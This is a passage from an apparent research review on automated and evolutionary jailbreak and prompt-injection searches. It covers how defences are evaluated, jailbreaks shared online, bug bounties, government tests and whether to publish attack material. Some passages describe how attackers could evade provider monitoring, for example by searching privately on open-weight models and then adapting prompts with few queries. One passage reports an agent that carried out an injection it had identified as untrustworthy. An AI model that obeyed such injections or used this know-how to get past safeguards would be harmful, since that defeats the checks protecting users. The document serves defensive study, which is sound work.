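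The search also seems to have been weak. He, Wang and colleagues chose cases in which an old, fixed injection already worked against the undefended model, but the genetic search found a working injection in only 57.5% of these cases for Qwen and 35% for Llama. The smaller budget may not be the main reason, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

The search may also have had too little information about its target. The paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, but the printed description for the mutating model covers only what an attacker can observe and doesn't mention the check against the user's request. In the MELON test, that kind of information made a 19-point difference. The paper's evaluation included no human attackers, and its search used a single random seed.

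RETA's drawbacks are moderate. After training, the Qwen agent completed 60.8% of its tasks when not under attack, down from 61.9%. Its average time on travel tasks rose from 7.7 to 16.7 seconds. Under attack, it completed fewer tasks than with MetaSecAlign, partly because it sometimes rejected outside data that it needed. In some of the remaining security failures, the agent identified the injection as untrustworthy in its reasoning but still carried it out.

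### Testing a defence with the search that built it

Because attack and defence searches can share most of their code, it is convenient to build a defence and test it with one tool. The minimax formula suggests why this is risky. Let $R$ be the set of attacks that a particular search can find. A developer who trains against that search chooses the defence

$$d^* = \arg\min_d \max_{a \in R} H(a,d),$$

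and a test with the same search estimates the worst harm within $R$. Real attackers can also use prompts outside $R$.

Suppose that defence 1 allows harm of at most 0.05 within $R$ but 0.80 outside it, and that defence 2 allows 0.15 within $R$ and 0.40 outside (invented numbers). The developer would choose defence 1 and report 0.05, although defence 2 has the lower worst-case harm. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run stays within $R$. Using one language model to write both the attacks and the defences could worsen the problem, since both would lack ideas that the model rarely produces.

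This argument is an inference. No study discussed here tests it directly with evolutionary search on both sides, but two provide related evidence. In the grid-world experiment by Kumar and colleagues, evolved rivals never got ahead of the cooperative team, but a 20-line handwritten program killed every member of the team. He, Wang and colleagues trained an early version of their defence on attacks from an existing reinforcement-learning method, which had converged on two main templates. The average success rate of injections from outside the training set fell, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a genetic search still succeeded 40% of the time.

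The finished RETA was trained against an attacker that used reinforcement learning, as did three of the six test attacks. On Qwen, it reduced the successes of those three from 31 to 1 out of 120, and those of the three search-based attacks from 46 to 6. This would fit a defence that works best against the kind of attack it was trained on. But on Llama, successes fell proportionally more for search, from 23 to 5, than for reinforcement learning, from 11 to 4. The counts are too small to show whether RETA works better against reinforcement learning than against search.

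### Judges that a search can fool

If the same judge scores both the search and the final test, its mistakes affect both. This is the main reason to doubt REPRO's 100% success rate. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's score depended on how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to raise the score by repeating a string many times, but the higher score didn't measure the defence's robustness. The team caught this because they checked all of their attacks by hand.

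The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the answers in three ways. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge was a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when it was a language model with detailed grading instructions. Of the 50 final answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

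In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the genetic search AutoDAN had an average attack success rate of 63% when judged by a phrase check, 7% by a trained classifier and 37% by a language model. They point out that this disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out, someone would have to label individual answers independently.

A judge also needs to detect when a system is safe only because it refuses too much. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) describes an evolutionary test that scores responses to harmful and harmless requests separately from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning worse performance. An agent that always refused scored 4.5 on harmful requests and 79.9 on harmless ones, while one that always tried to comply scored 69.1 and 7.7. Averaging the two scores would hide most of this difference, giving 42 for the first agent and 38 for the second.

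The experiments with this test also show how the choice of judge can affect conclusions about the search. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the judge and the model generating mutations, mutation alone averaged 54.8 on harmful requests, and sampling from an existing collection of prompts without mutation averaged 42.9. With a Qwen model as judge, the ranking reversed, with mutation alone at 19.8 and sampling at 40.2. Combining the two methods scored highest under both judges, with 79.8 under Gemini and 61.8 under Qwen. Pai and colleagues ran each version for only ten steps from one seed, so chance may explain some of these differences.

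Their scale may count harmless answers as failures. Under the published formula, an answer that fully accepts a harmful request but contains nothing harmful scores 55. Most scores in the first mutation-only run were close to 53, so many of the answers counted as failures may have been harmless.

### Budgets and simple baselines

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared 11 attacks using the same targets, judge and limit on calls to the target. With five calls to Llama 3.1 8B per request, TAP succeeded 60.5% of the time and best-of-N, which only tries random variations, succeeded 43.5% of the time. With 100 calls, best-of-N did better, at 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP.

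This study also compares evolution with random sampling at an equal budget, which most jailbreak papers do not do. The table shows success rates within 100 calls. GPTFuzzer is an older method that mutates a pool of jailbreak templates and keeps those that work.

| Attack | Llama 3.1, two models | gpt-oss, two models | GPT-4o | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 94.5% | 81.5% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
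| Rainbow Teaming | 97.0% | 36.3% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80.5% | 21.3% | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| AutoDAN | 33.5% | 21.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% |

On average, random sampling beat all three evolutionary methods, and eight fixed, hand-written templates did better still, averaging 90.7%. Rainbow Teaming did better than sampling on the Llama models and GPT-4o, but failed on every request to one of the gpt-oss models.

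The comparison's budget of 100 calls is very small for AutoDAN, since a single search step in Nguyen and colleagues' version scores 256 candidates. The attacking model also had only 7 billion parameters, which may have weakened the evolutionary methods. Evolution may be useful with a larger budget or a better model, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who credits it with a high success rate.

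An even simpler baseline is to repeat the request. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once, none succeeded under any of their judges. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, at least one answer passed the language-model judge for half of the requests. AutoDAN scored zero on the same model with the same judge, although it was judged on only one final answer per request. Some of the answers to the repeated requests were incoherent or off topic, so 50% may be too high. Still, a search that uses thousands of calls should at least do better than repeating the request.

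Calls to the target are only part of the compute an attack uses. *Fair ASR* counts calls to the attacking model separately, because some methods make fewer calls to one model by making more to the other. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for such tests, also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample answers to it. This distinction matters for evolved prompts that work on many requests, because finding one may take 100,000 queries, but anyone who has a copy can then use it with a single query.

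### What a sound report states

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a claim that a defence is robust or an attack is strong. The last column shows which items are recommendations from the literature and which are this report's inferences.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker could see and change, and whether they knew how the defence works | Recommended by Dong and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues |
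| Budget curve | Success at each number of calls up to a stated limit, with the attacking model's calls listed separately | Recommended in *Fair ASR* |
| Judge | A definition of success and evidence that the judge applies it correctly | Recommended by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Independent judge | Results from a judge that played no part in the search | Inference; REPRO's developers suggest it for their own system |
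| Repeated runs | The number of independent searches and the spread of their results | Recommended by Dong and colleagues |
| Repeated requests | Success from asking the same thing many times | Recommended by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Random sampling | Success from the same number of new prompts by the same model, without selection | Inference |
| Unseen attacks | Results for a kind of search, a mutating model and starting prompts that the defence's developers did not use | Inference, though several studies already hold out some attacks |
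| Human testers | How many people tried, for how long and with what information | Testing by people recommended by Nasr and colleagues; the details are an inference |
| Helpfulness | Harmless tasks completed, both with and without an attack | Recommended by He, Wang and colleagues |

Few studies come close to covering the whole list. Nasr and colleagues used human testers and measured helpfulness, but they ran the genetic search only once per case and had no random-sampling baseline. The tests of RETA lacked repeated runs, a random-sampling baseline and human testers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) covers two of the items, since it limits the number of queries per harmful goal and measures answer quality for each defence.

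Some of the missing items take little work. A second judge can grade saved answers without new calls to the target, and repeated requests need no attack code. Human testing takes more work, but Nasr and colleagues suggest that researchers at least spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might be weak. They also suggest then releasing the defence in a form that others can easily attack.

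## What is known from deployed systems

Commercial services change over time and close attackers' accounts, unlike the targets in most of the experiments described so far. Researchers have studied the jailbreaks that people write and share by hand, and developers and one government institute have published results from organised attacks on real products. There is much less evidence about automated search by real attackers, and none of the cases below shows a criminal or a spy evolving prompts.

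### Jailbreaks that people share

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or contributed to public datasets, nearly all from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. 79% of the accounts posted only one jailbreak, but 28 accounts kept improving and posting them for more than 100 days.

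Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average these came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and vary a prompt that works, while other prompts soon vanish, which would be mutation and selection without an algorithm. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a family with more prompts will usually involve more accounts and last longer, whatever made it popular.

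Visitors to JailbreakChat voted prompts up or down, and the site listed the most popular first, so the votes acted as a rough fitness score. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used archived vote counts to simulate the spread of jailbreaks during 2023. For each day, it drew prompts with probability proportional to their net votes, the same rule EvoPrompt uses to choose parents.

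The resemblance is limited, though, because people want different things from a jailbreak. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 85 of the 168 men who had tried jailbreaking wanted information that a chatbot had refused to give. Slightly more wanted to explore the chatbot's limits or to be entertained. A vote for an amusing prompt is weak evidence that it would help someone seeking dangerous instructions. People also hide good prompts from each other, whereas an evolutionary program can use every candidate in its population. One family of prompts in Shen and colleagues' data took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked others not to post it publicly.

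### How shared jailbreaks change over time

Updates can quickly make a jailbreak prompt ineffective. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the larger families on ChatGPT. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on average against a version from March 2023, but 39 of them succeeded less than 10% of the time against the version released that November. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate against the new version from 48% to 86%. The update may have relied partly on recognising familiar wording, which is a weak defence against any search that mutates text.

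Detectors also go out of date. When Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and didn't update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining a detector every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, cut the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the shared jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues left out attacks made by optimisation, which they considered rarer, expensive and dependent on expertise, and they assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. Their results therefore don't cover an evolutionary search that uses the detector's decisions as feedback, since it would both optimise its attacks and adapt to the detector.

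Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) dispute the common picture of jailbreaking as an escalating arms race. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they examined collections containing 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the collection that covered a long enough period to show changes over time, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update.

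However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if a classifier rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the model's side was toxic too. This method could count an insult as a jailbreak attempt and miss a polite, elaborate request for weapon instructions. Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks by their purpose, and found that jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and tended to get longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Both studies could be right, because they measured very different things. Creo and colleagues also accept that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks than ordinary users do, and automated search is an obvious way to do so.

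There is less evidence on newer models. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi et al., 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models. The attacks transferred poorly between models. If that is typical, someone who copies a prompt from a forum will often have to adapt it, which a program could do.

### What attackers have been seen doing

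The closest thing to evolutionary search in these reports of real attacks involves malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If any product did, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the malware until none detected it.

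This loop has a score, a source of variation and a stopping rule. It altered programs rather than prompts, and it seems closer to refining a single candidate than to evolution, since Anthropic describes no population. Still, it shows that at least one capable attacker has automated a search against a defence and used the results in live operations. The same group could probably automate a search for jailbreaks if it needed them.

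The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody does this. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new, so they aren't a sample of all misuse. If an attacker evolves prompts on a private copy of an open-weight model, the target model's developer will see only the finished prompt, which might look like any other jailbreak.

Researchers have built such tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. The announcement shows that skilled researchers can do this, but not that any criminal has done it.

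### Bounties and public challenges

Companies pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its constitutional classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two challenges in which people had to get detailed answers to every question on a fixed list. A later Anthropic post gives results for a redesigned system.

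| System tested | People | Hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, ten questions | 183 | over 3,000 | 0 |
| Improved version, eight questions | 339 | about 3,700 | 1 |
| Redesigned version | not given | over 1,700 | 0 |

The prototype did well partly because it refused too many harmless requests, which made it impractical. The improved version raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days of its seven-day public demonstration. Four participants then did, but Anthropic judged only one of their methods universal and a second borderline. The redesigned version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

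The drop in false alarms is impressive, but the counts of universal jailbreaks can't show that the newest system is harder to break. Suppose that testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, as in the demonstration. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is then

$$e^{-1700/3700} \approx 0.63.$$

A system no stronger than the one in the demonstration would therefore pass the later test more often than not. Hours are also a crude measure because testers vary so much in skill.

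These challenges are small by the standards of automated search. The demonstration involved just over 300,000 chat interactions, or about 900 per participant. Lapid and colleagues' largest search for a universal suffix used about half that many queries (150,000). A person can learn much more from each failure than that search did, but a few thousand hours of human effort could still miss weaknesses that a large automated search would find, just as Nasr and colleagues' search missed weaknesses that people found.

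OpenAI runs similar programmes for biological misuse. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one that would get answers to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The size of the reward doesn't measure how hard the system is to break, though a larger reward may attract more effort.

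### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures resistance by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The institute had found one for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

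This comparison exaggerates the general trend. The 10 minutes for the first model covers finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but not the work of discovering it, while the second model required a new attack. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. The institute found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

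More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition on attacking agents, capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. All these results are for models released by October 2025, so they don't establish how long an expert would need to break models from late 2026.

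A jailbreak's usefulness to an attacker also depends on how well the jailbroken model answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to as low as 32%, which would make them much less useful. But the UK institute's jailbreaks gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) also reports that frontier models keep their abilities when jailbroken. It used 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Each is a fixed template, so using it on a new request takes no further search.

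### What a live service does to a search

One of the two reasons Anthropic gives for why a real attack would be harder than its demonstration is that a real attacker gets less reliable feedback. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone seeking a weapon would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they worked. An attacker can use a second model as a judge, but the search will also favour wrong answers that the judge accepts. The lack of reliable feedback protects against dangerous technical help more than against other harms. If a prompt injection is meant to make an agent send an email, the attacker only has to check an inbox to see whether it worked.

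The second reason is that the company can respond. It left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, but on a live service it could update them and investigate users who keep setting them off. Evolutionary search is vulnerable to this because it produces so many failed prompts. As an invented example, suppose that a provider detects 10% of a search's prompts and closes an account at the fifth detection. An account would then last 50 queries on average, and a search of 20,000 queries would use up about 400 accounts. A search of 24 queries, the median in most of REPRO's tests, would finish before the account closed about 91% of the time. Monitoring should therefore be much more effective against large searches than against searches that start from a good population and succeed almost at once.

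Companies close accounts for misuse, but the totals they publish show little about prompt search. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects attempts to find jailbreaks. Attackers can get around bans by using someone else's account. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The key's owner would normally also have to pay for the queries.

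The price of queries is probably a smaller obstacle than detection. GEPA's run on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86. A search against a more expensive model could cost far more, but many attackers could still afford it.

A provider can also change the target while the search is running. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious for accounts that it considers high-risk, and has made its safeguards better at assessing several conversations together. If OpenAI starts to consider an account high-risk halfway through a search, later candidates are tested against a stricter model than earlier ones, so their scores are no longer comparable. The search program might discard a prompt that would have worked from an ordinary account.

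Searching on an open-weight model avoids all of these obstacles, but the resulting prompts then have to transfer to the deployed system, and AutoDAN's prompts rarely transferred from a weaker model to a stronger one. An attacker might therefore search mostly in private and use a few queries on the real service to adapt the best candidates, which would leave the provider much less to detect.

### Automated attacks by developers

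Developers can search their own models without any of these limits. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improved its safeguards' coverage of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company tested the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

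The new automated attacks are a more informative test than the old jailbreaks, which are static. However, the overview gives no success rate for the new attacks and doesn't describe how the attackers work, so it is unclear whether they use evolutionary search. Anthropic's post on the redesigned classifiers lists automated red-teaming as a possible future source of better training data.

Neither that post nor OpenAI's overview mentions an evolved defensive prompt. They mainly describe safety training, classifiers and monitoring, which a user can't override just by adding text to a conversation. A company might use an optimiser to write parts of its system prompts without announcing it, so public sources don't show how common this is.

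## Whether to publish search methods, code and evolved prompts

Researchers who evolve jailbreaks have to decide which parts of their work to publish: the general search algorithm, the code that turns it into an attack, the seed prompts that start the search, the prompts it found, and its success rate against each model. Attackers can already download good prompt optimisers, so another description of an algorithm helps them little. A tested jailbreak helps them more, because anyone can copy it and use it within a minute.

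### What researchers have released

Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences, make the strongest case for publishing. They accept that others could misuse their attack, but think withholding it "would be more dangerous", because developers without good public tests would deploy defences that only appear robust. Their paper includes examples of successful attacks, some shortened. They notified the companies whose models they used of the human red-teaming competition. They don't mention advance notice of the results in their ethics statement, but the team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

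Shamsi and colleagues, who repurposed ordinary prompt optimisers for harmful ends, also favour open disclosure. They recommend access controls and monitoring wherever people use such techniques, but it is hard to see what anyone could still control. The optimisers are free to download, and the paper's appendix includes the main addition, a set of grading instructions for the judge. Haize Labs had already put code for a similar attack online.

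AutoDAN's algorithm, code and starting prompts are all public. Liu and colleagues published the algorithm in 2023, and later researchers still use the code and prompts. *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, Sun and Karafili's paper for the 2026 security conference CODASPY, links to the code. *CRaFT* (2026), a study of how models represent refusal, starts its AutoDAN runs from the original prompts.

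*REPRO* gives the fullest explanation of a release decision. Alotaibi and Ahmed published the code, the library of rewriting strategies and the seed prompts, but not the full set of attacks the search found. They didn't notify the developers of the commercial models beforehand, explaining that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks, the strategies came from published papers, and the full set of attacks stayed private.

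The second reason is weaker than it looks, because they also report that crossover often found combinations absent from the original library. They plan to notify developers first when future results include previously unreported attack structures, and by that standard they arguably should have done so this time. The third reason doesn't fully hold either, because the release contains complete histories of some searches and the paper ranks the five most effective strategies for each family of models.

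Other recent jailbreak studies, most of which don't use evolutionary search, vary in their disclosure policies. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) and *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) both report giving notice before publication. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, gave none, on the grounds that its general approaches were already well known. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight open-weight models by an industry and academic consortium, has the most restrictive policy.

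| Work | Attack material released | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| *REPRO* | Code, strategy library, seed prompts, some search histories | None before submission |
| Qi and colleagues (DARWIN) | Attack code and settings | None mentioned in the ethics statement |
| Sun and Karafili | Seed templates and settings for each model | "Promptly", with no date |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Templates without harmful requests | Four companies, before submission |
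| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | Templates without harmful examples | OpenAI, before publication |
| *ADVERSA* | General categories of attack | None |
| Maple and colleagues | General categories of attack | Consultation with industry before release |

### The arguments for and against publishing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a name to the basic worry. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his types fit this case:

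- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A working jailbreak belongs here.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. An example is the idea of giving a prompt optimiser a score for harm.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. A table of which technique works best on which model does this.

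The attention hazard matters most for the current debate, because researchers often defend a release by pointing out that the material was already public. Bostrom argues that further discussion can do harm even when material is public. An adversary has countless options and doesn't know which are worth trying, so a publication that picks out the best ones saves the adversary some of the searching. This applies quite well to jailbreaking, where hundreds of old techniques are public and an attacker would like to know which still work.

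Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since people may take secrecy as a sign that it is valuable. He lists the harms but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his paper isn't enough to decide what to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, provide a way to weigh the benefits of publication against its harms, at least for security. They ask whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway and whether each could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good fix exists, how many more people would work on one, and how hard it would be to spread. Among attackers, publication most helps those who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. A scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled attackers, while code helps less skilled ones, because the skilled could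 rebuild it from the paper.

This exposes a flaw in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*'s argument for publishing its method. The paper concludes that hiding the method would protect little because the attack needs only ordinary access to a model. But an attack can be trivial to carry out and still hard to think of, and publishing such an attack gives it to the largest possible number of people. The conclusion would follow if many attackers had already found the method, but that claim needs its own evidence.

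Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that excuse, so they suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. The decision should still take into account what attackers already have. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, contains material malicious users can already produce, because the code for most attacks is open. The JailbreakBench team still shared its material with leading AI companies before release.

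Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. Much of their argument concerns misuse that exploits social habits. For example, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before the current wave of jailbreak research, so their conclusion may not apply to it. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could justify a release that slightly harms security.

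Nasr and colleagues give the best reply for this field, because they name a specific harm from secrecy. But their argument supports publishing methods and results much more than publishing prompts, because a developer with a new defence needs a search that adapts to it, and a list of last year's successful prompts would be another static test.

### What each kind of release adds

The table gives a rough judgement of each kind of release, assuming the attacker already has a public optimiser such as GEPA. The ratings are inferences from the experiments, and nobody has measured them directly.

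| Release | Extra help for the attacker | Extra help for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| General algorithm | Small | Large |
| Attack-specific code | Moderate | Large |
| Seed library that works on current models | Large | Moderate |
| Evolved prompt for one request | Small if the code is public | Small |
| Evolved prompt for many requests | Large | Small to moderate |
| Overall success rate for each model | Small | Large |
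| Best technique for each model | Moderate | Moderate, mainly for that model's developer |

#### The algorithm and the code

Withholding a general optimiser would do more harm than good, even if it were still possible. People also use such optimisers to write defensive prompts, protect private data and improve ordinary products, so a restriction would affect them too. Attackers would lose little, because they could still use older optimisers.

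Attack-specific code is a harder case because it can give whoever downloads it more than a list of known tricks. Qi and colleagues compared their system, DARWIN, with a simple attacker that chose at random from 200 strategies collected from outside sources. With at most 60 queries per request, the simple attacker succeeded 25.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DARWIN, also with 200 strategies, succeeded 78.2% of the time. The two used different strategies as well as different ways of choosing them, so the code alone may not account for the whole gap.

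REPRO's attack-writing model runs on a single consumer graphics card, so many people could run its code. But withholding code protects less than it used to, because a coding model can write much of it from a detailed paper. Defenders also need the code, because without it each team would have to rebuild the attack before testing its own defence, and a poor copy would make the defence look stronger than it is.

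#### Seeds

The case for withholding seed prompts is stronger than the case for withholding the search algorithm. A better starting prompt helped AutoDAN more than its hierarchical algorithm did, and REPRO's starting prompts often succeeded without any evolution. But in most runs, those prompts included attacks that had worked on earlier requests, which Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly cite as a reason for caution. So a collection of past successes may be more useful to an attacker than the search itself.

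The argument for publishing seed prompts is that many are already public. Sun and Karafili started from a jailbreak that had circulated on blogs and forums, and had ChatGPT rephrase it. Publishing it again probably gave attackers little. But most old jailbreaks stop working after a while, so a list tested against current models would be far more useful to attackers than an archive of old prompts.

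Researchers sometimes publish a template with the harmful request removed, as *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* did. This keeps offensive material out of the paper but offers limited protection, because an attacker already knows what to ask for and lacks only the template.

#### Evolved prompts

The value of withholding a prompt depends on how hard it would be to find again. With REPRO's code, an attacker could typically find a new jailbreak for one request in a few dozen queries. Without earlier successes to start from, rebuilding a set of 50 attacks on GPT-4o-mini would take about 20,000 queries at REPRO's average rate. Withholding the prompts therefore gives a little protection to hosted models, where monitoring might detect such a search.

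Publishing a prompt that works on many requests, however, would save later attackers the work of searching for one and the risk of being detected during the search. REPRO's searches for such a prompt ran for as long as 17 hours per target.

Researchers also can't assume that a prompt is harmless just because they evolved it on an obsolete model. Sun and Karafili sent prompts that had worked on Llama 2 to newer OpenAI models without changing them. GPT-5 answered 83.7% of the prompts from their genetic algorithm without a standard refusal phrase, compared with 25.4% of those evolved on Vicuna. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, since an answer without a refusal phrase can still be useless and the test cut answers off at 128 tokens. But they fit AutoDAN's finding that prompts evolved on a more resistant model transfer better.

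Defenders can use evolved prompts to train filters, and outsiders can use them to check whether a judge counted useless answers as successes. Withholding the prompts from everyone would prevent both uses, but a researcher can share them privately with the affected developer and with people who want to check the results.

#### Results by model

Publishing an overall success rate is enough to show customers which models resist attack and to put pressure on developers whose models fail. A breakdown by technique and model also shows attackers which techniques to try first, while its main defensive use is for the company that has to fix the problem. This makes REPRO's ranking of strategies by model family awkward to publish. The ranking could save an attacker time even though the evidence for it is weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that the order depends on their own library, and they didn't keep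 the counts needed to show how large the differences were.

### Why fixing a model differs from patching software

Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw, give it time to prepare a patch, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works because a patch fully removes the flaw, spreads automatically over the internet, and often takes only weeks to make. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

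A company can change a hosted language model for everyone at once, as it can a website, but the change may not remove the flaw. Blocking only the reported prompts fixes very little. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on attacks from Rainbow Teaming didn't stop a new search from finding others, and small changes of wording made old jailbreaks more effective against an updated ChatGPT.

A simple model shows when a delay before publication is worthwhile. Suppose that attackers would find the same weakness independently after $m$ months on average, and that the chance of discovery is the same in every month. The chance that nobody finds it during a delay of $T$ months is then

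$$e^{-T/m}.$$

With $m = 12$, the developer has a 92% chance of fixing the problem first if the fix takes one month, and a 37% chance if it takes a year. Delaying publication protects almost nobody if any attacker with public code can find the weakness in an afternoon, which may be true of many evolved prompts for single requests. A delay is more useful for a new kind of attack or a prompt that works on many requests.

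If the fix doesn't generalise, a longer delay won't solve the problem. It would help more to give the developer the search program as well as the prompts, so that it can run new attacks on each attempted fix. REPRO's developers offer something close to this. On request, they share the attacks found on a company's models and the configuration needed to reproduce them.

Advance notice helps least with open-weight models. The developer can improve the next version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and a published prompt will keep working on those copies. However, withholding the prompt protects these models only slightly, because someone with the weights can search privately without limit or train the safety behaviour away. The more important risk is that prompts found on an open model will also work on hosted ones.

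#### The cost of withholding everything

Maple and colleagues keep the MLCommons benchmark's prompts, templates, procedures, code and detailed settings strictly secret from general readers, and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They want to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from tuning models to the test. The second reason is a good one, because a private set of attacks stays informative for longer.

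Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak. The automatic evaluators may also have made mistakes, and the paper found that language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. To start telling these explanations apart, readers would need the prompts and answers, which the public paper doesn't include.

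A middle option is to publish only some of the material. AILuminate, MLCommons's related benchmark of ordinary harmful requests, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official test set. A jailbreak benchmark could similarly publish old attacks and keep new ones private. Outsiders could then check the method on the public attacks, but they would have to trust the results on the private ones.

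### Publishing defences

Defensive research can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector improved again after training on many of those, but Shevlane and Dafoe still count the filtering result as a reason against making detectors freely available.

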